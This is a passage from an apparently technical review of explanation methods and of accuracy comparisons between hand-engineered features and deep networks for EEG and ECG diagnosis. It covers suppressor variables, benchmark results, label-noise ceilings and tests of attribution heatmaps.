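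So the reply is right about what the model uses, and Haufe's group is right that this does not show what is biologically different in the disease. An explanation could serve both purposes by listing channel 2 and noting that it cancels noise in channel 1, but attribution methods supply only a number.

### Defining the question before choosing a method

Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion on the habit of inventing an explanation method first and looking for uses afterwards. They ask developers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data where the correct answer is known. Only then should developers work on other qualities, such as robustness. For several common uses, including scientific discovery, they propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property, under which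 a method may mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

They hold interpretable models to the same standard, and therefore consider the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading. This is right for questions about biology, but it goes too far for explaining how a model calculated one patient's score, because a short regression table shows exactly that and a network has no equivalent.

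Checking each feature's association with the outcome separately would exclude pure suppressors, but it can also exclude features that matter only in combination. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a case with two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The label is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. No single input is associated with the label, but the three together determine it, because (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

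Their method, PatternLocal, is meant to keep x₁ and x₂ while rejecting x₃. Like LIME, it starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input. It then uses training examples from the neighbourhood to convert the weights into an activation pattern. Where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the weights of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are in the ratio 1:2:1, so the suppressor x₃ appears as important as x₁. But x₃ has a covariance of V with x₁, −V with x₂ and V with itself, where V is the variance of d. Its covariance with the approximate score is therefore V − 2V + V = 0, and the pattern gives it no importance. This calculation assumes that x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary together in the neighbourhood as they do in the whole dataset.

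In tests on artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods when the model had to combine two shapes or recognise shapes that moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, it did no better, and sometimes worse, than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model. The researchers also tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, which users don't have for real recordings. PatternLocal needs enough training examples that resemble the case being explained, and it works best when the examples line up with one another. Heartbeats can be aligned on the QRS complex, but an alpha wave can be at any phase when an EEG epoch begins, so the method would probably work less well on raw EEG. Gjølbye and colleagues describe such importance maps as suggestive, not definitive.

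Martin and Haufe (2026), whose *cc-Shapley* brings in causal knowledge, give the hypothetical example of a blood glucose test for diabetes in patients who have eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. After an intake of 100, a healthy patient would average 125, so a reading of 130 is unremarkable. After an intake of 20, a healthy patient would average only 93, so the same reading suggests diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, therefore show a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for interpreting the reading, but it does not mean that large breakfasts protect people from the disease.

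Martin and Haufe's version of Shapley values gives breakfast no importance, but it requires a diagram of what causes what. That diagram is easy to draw for the glucose example, but with hundreds of EEG features in a psychiatric disorder, it is largely what researchers are trying to discover.

### Other limits of engineered features

Weights can also be arbitrary. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes record the same delta power x, and the best score is 2x. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1) all give the same score for every patient, but a reader could conclude from them that only one electrode matters, that both matter equally, or that they have opposite effects. The weights a study reports depend on technical choices. A penalty on squared weights splits them evenly, while one that favours few non-zero weights may keep only one electrode. Real features are rarely identical, but when they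 are close, a slightly different group of patients can considerably change the weights. The activation pattern is more stable here, at 0.5 for each electrode in all three cases. It still cannot separate two brain processes that rise and fall together. Haufe and colleagues note that data analysis alone cannot show whether such processes are naturally linked or the experiment happened to trigger both at once.

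Large feature sets are harder to interpret. KnowEEG, a hand-engineered pipeline, uses 783 features, which form 306,153 pairs, and any feature may be a suppressor, meaning that it cancels noise in another. Keeping only a few features leaves fewer pairs to check, but a selected feature can still be a suppressor.

Even a feature with a clear name may have several sources. Haufe and colleagues analysed five minutes of EEG from a person sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed. Of the five strongest components in the alpha band, two came from the sides of the central region, where the motor system produces its own rhythm, and three came from the visual areas at the back of the head. A single value for alpha power can combine all five. A feature's source may also lie outside the brain, as with drift from sweating.

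A complete account of a pipeline also does not cover anything its designers left out. In the experiment with delayed channels, a table of the band powers' contributions would have accounted for every prediction without showing that timing mattered.

Finally, a feature can be associated with a disease without being a useful target for treatment. A blocked coronary artery can raise the ST segment, but a drug that only flattened the segment would not reopen the artery. Haufe and colleagues similarly point out that when a method recommends changing a model's inputs, the change may alter the prediction without affecting the patient's condition.

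### What a known definition still makes possible

Engineered features still have the advantage that researchers can investigate each one outside the model. To interpret the negative weight on gamma power, for example, they can compare gamma power directly in patients and healthy people. If they find no difference, the weight probably reflects a suppressor. They can also record muscle activity with EMG to see whether it accounts for the gamma power. Another laboratory can compute the same feature from its own recordings without the model.

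Testing features one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, and in the experiment by Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda, testing channels this way produced some false positives when the signal was strong. But when the features are hand-engineered, researchers know what they have tested. They can also test whether a network's feature 23 differs between patients and healthy people, but if it does, they still have to find out what it measures, and a newly trained network may not contain it.

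## How much accuracy deep networks add in direct comparisons

A fair comparison uses the same recordings, labels and split between training and test patients for both the hand-engineered pipeline and the deep network. In the best-matched EEG comparisons, deep networks have been barely more accurate. In the largest ECG comparison, on predicting death within a year, the gain was clear but modest. Some studies report much bigger gains, but several of these are due more to a weak hand-engineered pipeline than to the network.

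### A tie on 3,000 clinical EEGs

Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology*, pointed out that in the late 2010s, networks seemed clearly better than engineered features at separating pathological EEGs from normal ones because papers on networks kept citing the same feature-based result as their baseline. That result, an accuracy of 78.8%, came from a pipeline that used only one type of feature, borrowed from speech recognition. Gemein and colleagues therefore built stronger feature-based pipelines and compared them with networks on the same data.

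The comparison used 2,993 recordings from 2,329 patients at Temple University Hospital, ranging from newborns to people in their nineties. Their diagnoses included epilepsy, stroke, depression and Alzheimer's disease. The test set had 276 recordings from patients who were not in the training set. Both approaches started from the same lightly cleaned signals from 21 electrodes.

Most of the hand-engineered pipelines cut each recording into six-second pieces, computed 8,631 features for each piece and took the median of each feature over the recording. The features covered power in eight frequency bands, the shape and irregularity of the waves, and synchrony between electrodes. One pipeline used only the 231 numbers in the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the 21 electrodes and the covariances of their 210 pairs. The networks took the voltages as input.

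| Model | Input | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | Voltages | 86.2% |
| Support vector machine | 231 variances and covariances | 85.9% |
| Automatically chosen mix of classifiers | 8,631 features | 84.7% |
| Four-layer convolutional network | Voltages | 84.6% |
| Shallow network modelled on band power | Voltages | 84.1% |
| Random forest | 8,631 features | 84.1% |
| EEGNet | Voltages | 83.4% |
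| Support vector machine | 8,631 features | about 81% |

The top two models differ in accuracy by less than one recording. Gemein and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models, but their test could hardly have detected one. It compared each pair of models by counting the recordings that only one of them got right. In 241 to 266 of the 276 recordings, both models were right or both were wrong, and Gemein and colleagues split these ties equally between the two. With ties split this way, one model needs about 30 more wins than the other to reach significance, which is a lead of more than ten percentage points.

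The scores are better evidence. The models disagreed often enough that a real difference of two to four points in either direction could have gone unnoticed, but a larger one probably would have been noticed.

The models also seem to have relied on similar information. When Gemein and colleagues strengthened the delta and theta activity at the temporal electrodes, on the sides of the head, the four-layer network's predictions shifted towards "pathological". The random forest's most important features in those bands came from one of the same electrodes. If most of the useful information lies in band power, a network can add little accuracy, as Rodriguez and colleagues found with artificial signals.

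The 8,631 engineered features have known definitions, but the random forest that combines them is too complex to follow, like the 500-tree forest for critically ill patients. The tie between engineered and learned features therefore doesn't show that a readable model can be as accurate as an unreadable one.

### The ceiling set by disagreement between experts

Gemein and colleagues suggest that all the models reached only about 86% accuracy because the labels are imperfect. In two older studies, pairs of neurologists classifying EEGs as normal or pathological agreed on 86% and 88% of them. A model that classifies a recording correctly is still marked wrong if the expert mislabelled it. The documentation for the Temple dataset reports agreement of 97% to 100%, but the reviewers were medical students who already knew the diagnoses.

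However, the rate at which two experts agree is not itself the ceiling. If both make mistakes independently at the same rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 86% then gives an error rate of about 7.6%. A perfect model would match one neurologist's labels about 92% of the time, or 94% if agreement is 88%. On these assumptions, the models in the table could still improve by six to eight points. Real experts probably share some mistakes, which would lower a perfect model's score. But a model can also learn those shared mistakes from the training labels, which would inflate its score. Gemein and colleagues put the likely limit near 90%, but consider it possible that 86% is already close to the optimum.

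Wrong test labels also shrink the distance between models, but not by much. If a model is truly right in a share a of cases, and its mistakes are independent of the expert's, its expected score is

score = e + (1 − 2e) × a

With 7.6% of test labels wrong, a real lead of 4 points would still show up as 3.4, so wrong test labels alone can't explain the tie. Wrong training labels may matter more, because a flexible model can fit them. This is consistent with Rudin's argument that complex models often fail to beat simple ones on noisy problems.

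When Gemein and colleagues compared the covariance pipeline with the four-layer network on the development data, 61% of the errors were on recordings that the other model classified correctly. This is some evidence against wrong labels causing most of the errors, because wrong labels should make different models fail on the same recordings. Yet a majority vote among these two models and the random forest reached only 85.5% accuracy on the test set. Several experts would have to label a large set of recordings independently to settle whether wrong labels caused most of the errors.

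Sleep staging has a similar limit. Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, cite 83% agreement between human scorers, falling to 63% for N1 and 67% for N3. They doubt that the small improvements in recent sleep-staging networks matter much when the labels are this uncertain.

### How a weak baseline flatters a network

The old score of 78.8% made networks look seven or eight points better than engineered features. The choice of feature-based method can also make networks look better within a single study. In *KnowEEG*, Sahota, Foumani and colleagues (2025) tested two feature-based methods alongside several networks. One, Catch22, computes 22 general-purpose statistics of a time series. The other, KnowEEG, computes 783 features per electrode, discards those with no detectable relation to the label, adds measures of the connections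 between electrodes and trains a random forest. The strongest network overall was EEG2Rep, which the researchers first trained on the same recordings without labels.

| Task | Catch22 | KnowEEG | EEG2Rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal EEG | 69.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 89.6% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| Mental workload | 55.7% | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Emotion | 59.1% | 61.5% | 60.4% |
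| Type of EEG event (balanced accuracy) | 33.7% | 45.1% | 53.0% |

On abnormal EEGs, the network scores 11 points higher than Catch22 but only 0.3 points higher than KnowEEG. These scores are lower than those in Gemein's study, even though the recordings come from the same collection, because here each model classified ten seconds at a time. The network has a clear lead only on event types, and that lead depends on the measure. KnowEEG has the higher F1 when common events count for more (78.3% against 75.1%), so the network is probably better at recognising the rare events. Sahota and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods overall, but five datasets are too few to support a firm conclusion.

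Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025) reported results more favourable to deep learning in *EEG-Bench*. They tested three foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many recordings, mostly without diagnostic labels, and then adapted to particular tasks. They compared these with a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, both using engineered features. The table gives the best balanced accuracy among the foundation models and among the feature-based classifiers.

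| Task | Test set | Engineered features | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal EEG | 276 recordings | 0.722 | 0.838 |
| Epilepsy | 389 recordings | 0.531 | 0.740 |
| Parkinson's disease | 153 recordings | 0.658 | 0.687 |
| Parkinson's disease, unfamiliar dataset | 39 recordings | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 11 recordings | 0.717 | 0.740 |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 28 recordings | 0.813 | 0.740 |
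| Schizophrenia | 13 recordings | 0.679 | 0.545 |
| Artifact or none | Short segments | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Type of artifact | Short segments | 0.437 | 0.430 |
| Sleep stage | Short segments | 0.671 | 0.192 |
| Seizure or none | Short segments | 0.572 | 0.588 |

Foundation models lead on seven of the eleven tasks, by almost 12 points on abnormal EEGs. But the abnormal EEG task uses the Temple recordings, with the same 276 in the test set, and Kastrati and colleagues computed their features with software written by Gemein's group. Gemein's pipelines reached 81% to 86% accuracy on those recordings, while the foundation model's balanced accuracy was 0.838. The two measures should be close because the classes are nearly equal in size, so the foundation model has no lead over the stronger pipelines. Kastrati and colleagues kept only the electrodes that their datasets had in common and cut all recordings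 to a uniform length, which may have lowered their baselines' accuracy.

Several other rows are also weak evidence. A score of 0.679 on schizophrenia corresponds to nine right answers out of 13. On brain injury, the best foundation model's score had a standard deviation of 0.173 over five training runs, more than twice the gap to the linear classifier. On sleep stages, the foundation models scored barely above chance, which is 0.167 with six classes. Kastrati and colleagues suspect the electrodes, because the sleep recordings used channels that were missing from the pretraining data of two of the models. RobustSleepNet, a network designed for sleep staging, reached a macro-F1 of 0.786 on the same 44 nights, according to scores that Van Der Donckt and colleagues collected, so the foundation models' failure isn't evidence against networks in general.

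### Why the 2026 benchmarks disagree

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) introduced EEG-Arena, a comparison of 30 foundation models with 25 other models on 57 tasks. The foundation models performed better on most tasks. However, *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 foundation models on 13 datasets, found that specialist models trained from scratch remained competitive across many tasks.

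Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies scored the models. EEG-Arena orders models by their average rank over the tasks that each model can accept. Ranks show which model won but not by how much, so a model that always wins by half a point looks dominant. Calling a model "competitive", however, is a judgement about margins. The two conclusions would both be right if foundation models won most tasks narrowly.

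The amount of labelled data probably explains some of the remaining disagreement between the two studies. Chen and colleagues trained ten foundation models twice on each task, once from their pretrained weights and once from random ones. Pretraining added an average of 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labelled training data and 8.2 with all of it. Liu and colleagues included a test in which each model had to adapt to a new person using 1% to 5% of the usual amount of data. If pretraining adds little in that setting, specialist models should perform about as well as foundation models. This explanation is an inference, since the two groups also used different tasks and models. Both groups found that larger foundation models are not reliably better than smaller ones.

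EEG-Arena provides very little evidence about engineered features, because 24 of its 25 baselines are deep networks. The exception is YASA, a sleep-staging program that feeds engineered features to boosted trees, and sleep is only one of the seven areas the benchmark covers. Comparing mostly deep networks seems to be common practice. Chen and colleagues' overview of eleven other benchmarks counts the deep baselines in each but has no column for traditional ones.

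EEG-Arena supports the claim that pretrained networks beat other networks, but it is still unclear whether they also beat a strong hand-engineered pipeline. If a network trained from scratch roughly ties with such a pipeline, and pretraining adds several points, foundation models should now be ahead. In the only close comparison among the studies here, by Sahota and colleagues, pretraining raised EEG2Rep's accuracy on abnormal EEGs from 77.9% to 80.5%, which only moved it from slightly behind the random forest to level with it. A benchmark on EEG-Arena's scale that included KnowEEG or Gemein's pipelines as baselines would be a much better test.

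### How the amount of data changes the result

Networks have to learn their features from the training data, so pipelines should do best on small datasets and networks should catch up on larger ones.

The sleep-staging results fit this expectation. Van Der Donckt and colleagues computed 131 features from two EEG channels, one channel of eye movements and one of muscle activity. They repeated this over windows of different lengths and over the neighbouring epochs, which gave 1,048 features for each 30-second epoch. They trained two models on these features: a logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They then compared the results with published scores for deep networks.

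On recordings from 22 people, the boosted trees had a macro-F1 of 0.795, and the only network in the table trained from scratch on that dataset had 0.786. On recordings from 20 people, the logistic regression tied with the best network trained from scratch at 0.809. Networks led on the two larger datasets. With 62 people, the best network scored 0.847 and the trees 0.817. With 78 people, the trees scored 0.775, behind three networks trained from scratch.

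This pattern is based on four datasets, which also differ in other ways. The network scores come from other papers, and many of those networks used fewer signals. Van Der Donckt and colleagues could not test the differences statistically because most of those papers give no results for individual people. The extra muscle channel made little difference, though, adding at most 0.008. On three of the four datasets, the logistic regression scored within 0.01 of the boosted trees or beat them, which suggests that the accuracy comes mostly from good features.

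Tang, Vargas-Calixto and colleagues (2025) ran the smallest study in this group, *FetalSleepNet*. They recorded EEG from 24 fetal sheep, using electrodes on the membrane around the brain, and labelled the recordings as REM sleep, non-REM sleep or an intermediate state. They trained almost the same network on either the voltages or engineered features, including band powers and measures of amplitude and complexity. So the study compares input features, and it doesn't compare a network with a simple classifier.

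| Input and training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Engineered features | 58.3 |
| Voltages, same type of network | 54.9 |
| Voltages, FetalSleepNet trained only on sheep | 57.3 |
| Voltages, FetalSleepNet pretrained on adult humans | 61.4 |
| The same, after matching the human spectrum to the sheep's | 62.5 |

When the models were trained only on the sheep, the engineered features did best, though by less than the typical variation between animals. FetalSleepNet overtook them when the researchers first trained it to recognise sleep stages in 78 adult humans and then retrained all its layers on the sheep. Rescaling the human recordings so that the power at each frequency matched the sheep average added another point. The features learned from adult humans were useful only as a starting point, because the score fell to about 19 when the researchers kept the human-trained filters fixed and retrained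 only the later layers.

The scores are low mainly because every model in the table had an F1 of 11 or less on the intermediate state, compared with 77 to 90 on the other two states. The labels also favoured engineered features to some degree, because the annotators defined REM and non-REM sleep by voltage and frequency.

Pretraining helped here with only 24 animals, whereas in EEG-Arena it did almost nothing when labels were scarce. The two findings are compatible because Tang and colleagues still had almost 15,000 labelled windows, and they pretrained on labelled sleep stages, which is nearly the same task. Foundation models mostly learn from unlabelled recordings of many kinds, so they may need more labelled examples before their pretraining helps with a particular diagnosis.

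Large amounts of unlabelled data can also help networks. Chen and colleagues pretrained one architecture on different amounts of EEG, from 600 to 30,000 hours. The largest amount raised the average score by 4.2 points over the smallest when the test recordings came from new people, and by 6.7 points when they came from people in the training set. Hand-engineered pipelines can't make comparable use of unlabelled recordings, so the networks' advantage may grow as collections of recordings do.

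### Diagnoses that ECG features already describe

Data alone does not decide the matter. It also depends on whether the label is something that people already know how to measure.

*Benchmarking Approaches*, by Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese, used PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 ten-second ECGs. The task was to assign each ECG to one of five groups: heart attack, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), changes in the ST segment or T wave, and normal. XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, received features from an ECG analysis program developed at the University of Glasgow. InceptionTime, a convolutional network, received the voltages. On the same ECGs, XGBoost had an average AUROC of 0.926 and a balanced accuracy of 0.709, compared with 0.882 and 0.644 for the network.

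These groups suit engineered features very well. A wide QRS complex is part of what cardiologists mean by a conduction disturbance, and the Glasgow program measures changes in the ST segment. These features are already close to the diagnoses, while the network has to learn to measure them from about 6,000 examples.

The result has some weaknesses as evidence against networks. Bickmann and colleagues tested only one architecture, and its performance varied by more than 6% between training runs on the same data. They also had features for only about 46% of the ECGs. When they trained the network on all the available ECGs, more than twice as many, its AUROC was 0.907, but the test set was also larger, so the scores are not directly comparable. Bickmann and colleagues think the Glasgow program may have failed to locate landmarks such as the QRS complex in the remaining ECGs. If so, the pipeline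 has no input for some of the most abnormal recordings, while a network can still produce a prediction.

### Predicting death from an ECG

Cardiology textbooks define no ECG pattern for death within a year, so a network has more room to find something new when predicting it. Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, tried to make this prediction using 1,775,926 ECGs from 397,840 patients of a regional health system in the United States. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so no patient was in both the training and test data at once.

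The network's input was the ECG voltages. It was compared with an XGBoost model that used 39 features from the clinical reports: nine measurements, such as heart rate, PR interval and QRS duration, and 30 named patterns, such as atrial fibrillation or a previous heart attack. About a quarter of the ECGs lacked the measurements, so the researchers retrained the network without those ECGs for the comparison. The table gives the AUROCs.

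| Input | ECG alone | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| 39 clinical features | 0.772 | 0.810 |
| Voltages | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Difference | 0.050 | 0.021 |

More than half of the network's advantage disappears when both models also receive the patient's age and sex. The network can probably estimate these to some extent from the ECG, so adding them improves its score less than the other model's. Since a hospital always knows a patient's age, the more relevant figure is the remaining advantage of 0.021, or about two more pairs in a hundred ranked correctly.

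The figure might be even smaller with a stronger baseline. The nine measurements cover intervals, rates and the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity, but not the height or shape of individual waves. A program like the one from Glasgow might have supplied some of these missing measurements. But the network's advantage did not depend on ECGs with obvious disease. Among the almost 300,000 ECGs that a physician had read as normal, its AUROC from the voltages alone was 0.805, again higher than that of the clinical features. The prediction remains rough for an individual patient. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network flagged 42% of the normal ECGs that were followed by death within a year, and 21% of the normal ECGs it flagged came from patients who died in that time.

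Raghunath and colleagues also tested whether people could see what the network had found. They showed three cardiologists 401 pairs of ECGs that physicians had read as normal, matched for age and sex. In each pair, only one patient had died within a year. The cardiologists picked the right ECG in 55% to 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. After studying 240 other pairs with the outcomes marked, the cardiologists repeated the test and scored between 50% and 75%.

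The researchers concluded that the patterns were "generally not visually apparent". This is fair as a description of the average, but at least some of the cardiologists could see a difference. With 401 pairs, guessing rarely gives a score more than five points from 50%, so scores of 68% and 75% are far above chance. The scores don't show how much better the network is than a cardiologist, because the researchers selected only pairs in which the network was both right and fairly confident, which guaranteed it a score of 100%.

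The cardiologists could also see the nine measurements for each ECG, which may explain some of their success. Across all ECGs in one test group, the patients the network predicted would die had an average heart rate of 85 beats per minute, compared with 72 for the others. The network may therefore rely partly on ordinary features such as heart rate, even when the ECG as a whole looks normal.

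## Tests of the methods that explain a network's predictions

When experts can't fully tell what a network is responding to, as with the one that predicted death within a year, researchers usually use attribution methods. These methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, and researchers display the scores as a heatmap. In tests on EEG and ECG networks, different methods often produced very different heatmaps for the same prediction. Some heatmaps barely change when researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers.

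### How the methods calculate importance

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the network's score and xᵢ is one voltage in the recording. It measures how fast the network's score changes with that voltage. Researchers often call a map of these gradients a saliency map.

Take a model that detects ischaemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle, from only two voltages in a heartbeat. The R peak, the top of the QRS complex, is r = 1.2 mV, and the ST segment is s = 0.2 mV above the baseline:

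f = 0.5r + 2s = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0

The gradients are 0.5 for the R peak and 2 for the ST segment, so a small change to the ST segment changes the network's output four times as much as an equal change to the R peak.

Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the voltage itself, which gives 0.6 for the R peak and 0.4 for the ST segment. The R peak now ranks first, although healthy people have R peaks just as tall. Its voltage is six times that of the ST segment, so its gradient counts six times as much. Even if the gradients were random numbers of similar size everywhere, the heatmap would still follow the outline of the ECG.

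Integrated gradients compares the recording x with a baseline recording b, often a flat line. It averages the gradient along the straight path from b to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Averaging the gradients along the path helps when a network's response levels off. Suppose the ST segment could add at most 0.3 to the network's output. At 0.2 mV it is past that limit, so its gradient is 0, which makes it seem irrelevant. On the path from a flat line to 0.2 mV, the gradient is 2 for the first three quarters of the way and 0 afterwards, an average of 1.5. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the correct contribution.

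Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and works backwards through the network. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its total, zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

The small number ε has the same sign as zⱼ and prevents division by zero. It also discards relevance from weakly active units. With ε = 0.5, a unit with zⱼ = 5 passes on 10/11 of its relevance, while a unit with zⱼ = 0.1 passes on only 1/6.

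Occlusion replaces part of the recording, usually with zeros, and measures how far the score drops. SHAP does this for every possible combination of inputs. If S is a set of inputs that keep their real values while the others take reference values, the importance of input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

A recording has far too many inputs for this sum, so programs such as DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate it.

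| Method | R peak, 1.2 mV | ST segment, 0.2 mV |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| LRP with ε near 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Occlusion with zeros | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients from a flat line | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients or SHAP from a healthy beat (r = 1.2, s = 0) | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Every row is a correct calculation for the same model. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, the flat line represents a recording with no heartbeat, and the healthy beat represents a person without the disease. A doctor who asks what is unusual about a patient wants the comparison with the healthy beat, but heatmaps usually aren't labeled with the question they answer.

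The tests also cover several other methods. DeepLift passes differences from a reference recording back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the recording. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive gradients as it works back through the network. GradCAM weights the outputs of a late convolutional layer by their gradients and stretches the result to the length of the recording.

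### Planted signals and scrambled networks

With real EEG, nobody knows which part of a recording a heatmap should mark. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) therefore simulated one-second recordings from 62 electrodes and planted the informative signals in them. The classes differed in the timing, sign or source of a brief deflection in one task, the frequency of a burst of waves in another, and the side of the head the signal came from in a third. The researchers trained a convolutional network on each task at five noise levels and applied 12 attribution methods.

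Researchers scored each method on whether it marked a signal planted in the data. They also randomised the network's weights and, separately, the training labels, to check whether the method's heatmaps changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the trained network learned.

DeepLift did best overall, closely followed by LRP and gradient × input. The last two gave nearly identical maps, as theory predicts for ReLU networks when ε is small. The plain gradient often marked the right place, but it changed little after either kind of randomisation, and guided backpropagation had the same problem. The plain gradient was also the most common method in the 33 EEG studies with explanations found in a literature search. GradCAM passed the randomisation tests and was good at finding the right electrodes, but its timing was poor.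 The network halves the time resolution four times before its last layer, so neighbouring GradCAM values are 64 ms apart, while one of the planted deflections was only about 50 ms wide.

In the frequency task, methods only had to mark when the burst occurred, not identify its frequency. The simulations may also have favored gradient × input and related methods, because the informative stretch was always one where the researchers had added something to the signal. In an ECG, the informative stretch can be nearly flat.

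Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, repeated the weight test in a much larger study of real ECGs. They used 873,710 ECGs from one Dutch hospital, each reduced to a single representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights, and the mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They made more than 1.5 million heatmaps with 12 methods. For the weight test, they randomised the weights of one network for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the atria, layer by layer from the output backwards. Most heatmaps lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some even when every layer was random.

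The EEG and ECG results agree about the gradient and guided backpropagation. But Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal point out that the gradient had passed the same kind of test on photographs, so a method's performance on images is a poor guide to its performance on signals. The leftover resemblance probably arises because even random filters respond most strongly where a signal changes sharply, which in an ECG is nearly always the QRS complex.

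### Heatmaps compared with cardiology guidelines

For some heart conditions, guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat to examine. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, used these regions to compare 13 gradient-based methods. They trained a separate network on PTB-XL for each of four conditions, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99. Two cardiologists marked the relevant region for each condition: the PR interval for atrioventricular block, the ST segment for ischaemia, and the QRS complex for right and left bundle branch block, in which the impulse is delayed through one side of the ventricles.

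The researchers used only ECGs that the network had correctly flagged, cut two heartbeats from each and stretched them to a common length. They added up the positive relevance over all heartbeats and electrodes and calculated what share fell in the marked region. They also used a rank correlation to measure how closely relevance followed the height of the signal. The table shows some of the methods, along with random scores and a "heatmap" that is a copy of the ECG.

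| Method | Correlation with signal height (mean) | PR interval, atrioventricular block | ST segment, ischaemia | QRS, right bundle branch block | QRS, left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.00 | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Copy of the ECG | 1.00 | 12.2% | 35.1% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Gradient | 0.07 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 56.9% | 47.7% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
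| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 58.3% | 14.7% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% |

SIGN replaces the voltage in the calculation with its sign, +1 or −1, so the size of the voltage no longer affects the result. In the two-voltage example, gradient × sign gives 0.5 and 2, the same as the gradient alone.

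LRP-ε looks excellent on the bundle branch blocks, where the relevant region is also the tallest. In ischaemia, it put only 4.6% of its relevance on the ST segment, against 38.1% for random scores and 63.8% for its SIGN version. To compare conditions, Gumpfer and colleagues rescaled the shares so that random scores get 0 and a perfect match gets 100:

normalised share = 100 × (share − random share) / (100 − random share)

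LRP-ε scored 96 on right bundle branch block and −54 on ischaemia. Nine of the 13 methods scored below zero on at least one condition, which was ischaemia for eight of them. The other four, gradient × input and the three methods with SIGN, scored above zero on every condition. The researchers rank methods by their lowest score on any condition, because a hospital would choose one method and use it for every disease.

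Signal height explains much, but not all, of this pattern. A relevance map that copied the ECG would have put 35.1% of its relevance on the ST segment, so signal height alone cannot explain why LRP-ε put only 4.6% there. One possible cause is the value of ε, which the researchers set to half the standard deviation of the input. This value is far too large for LRP to match gradient × input, and it removes relevance from weakly active units. The plain gradient hardly followed signal height, yet it still fell slightly below chance on ischaemia.

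These figures measure agreement with guidelines rather than faithfulness, as Gumpfer and colleagues stress. If a network recognised ischaemia from the T wave, which lies outside the marked region, a faithful heatmap would score badly and the SIGN version would be falsely reassuring.

The researchers reply that all the methods explained the same network on the same recordings, so the network can't account for the difference between 4.6% and 63.8%. The difference shows that a user can't treat the two heatmaps as interchangeable. It doesn't show that either is wrong, because the methods calculate different things. In the two-voltage example, the gradient puts 80% of the importance on the ST segment and gradient × input puts 40%, although both are calculated exactly.

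Gumpfer and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested one network design on one dataset, included no condition that depends on the rhythm over several beats, and counted relevance in the right part of the heartbeat even if it was on an electrode that cardiologists would ignore. They disclose that SIGN is their own invention. However, the advantage of LRP-ε with SIGN does not depend on the exact borders of the regions, since it kept the best worst-case score when the researchers widened or narrowed every region by up to 4% of the heartbeat on each side.

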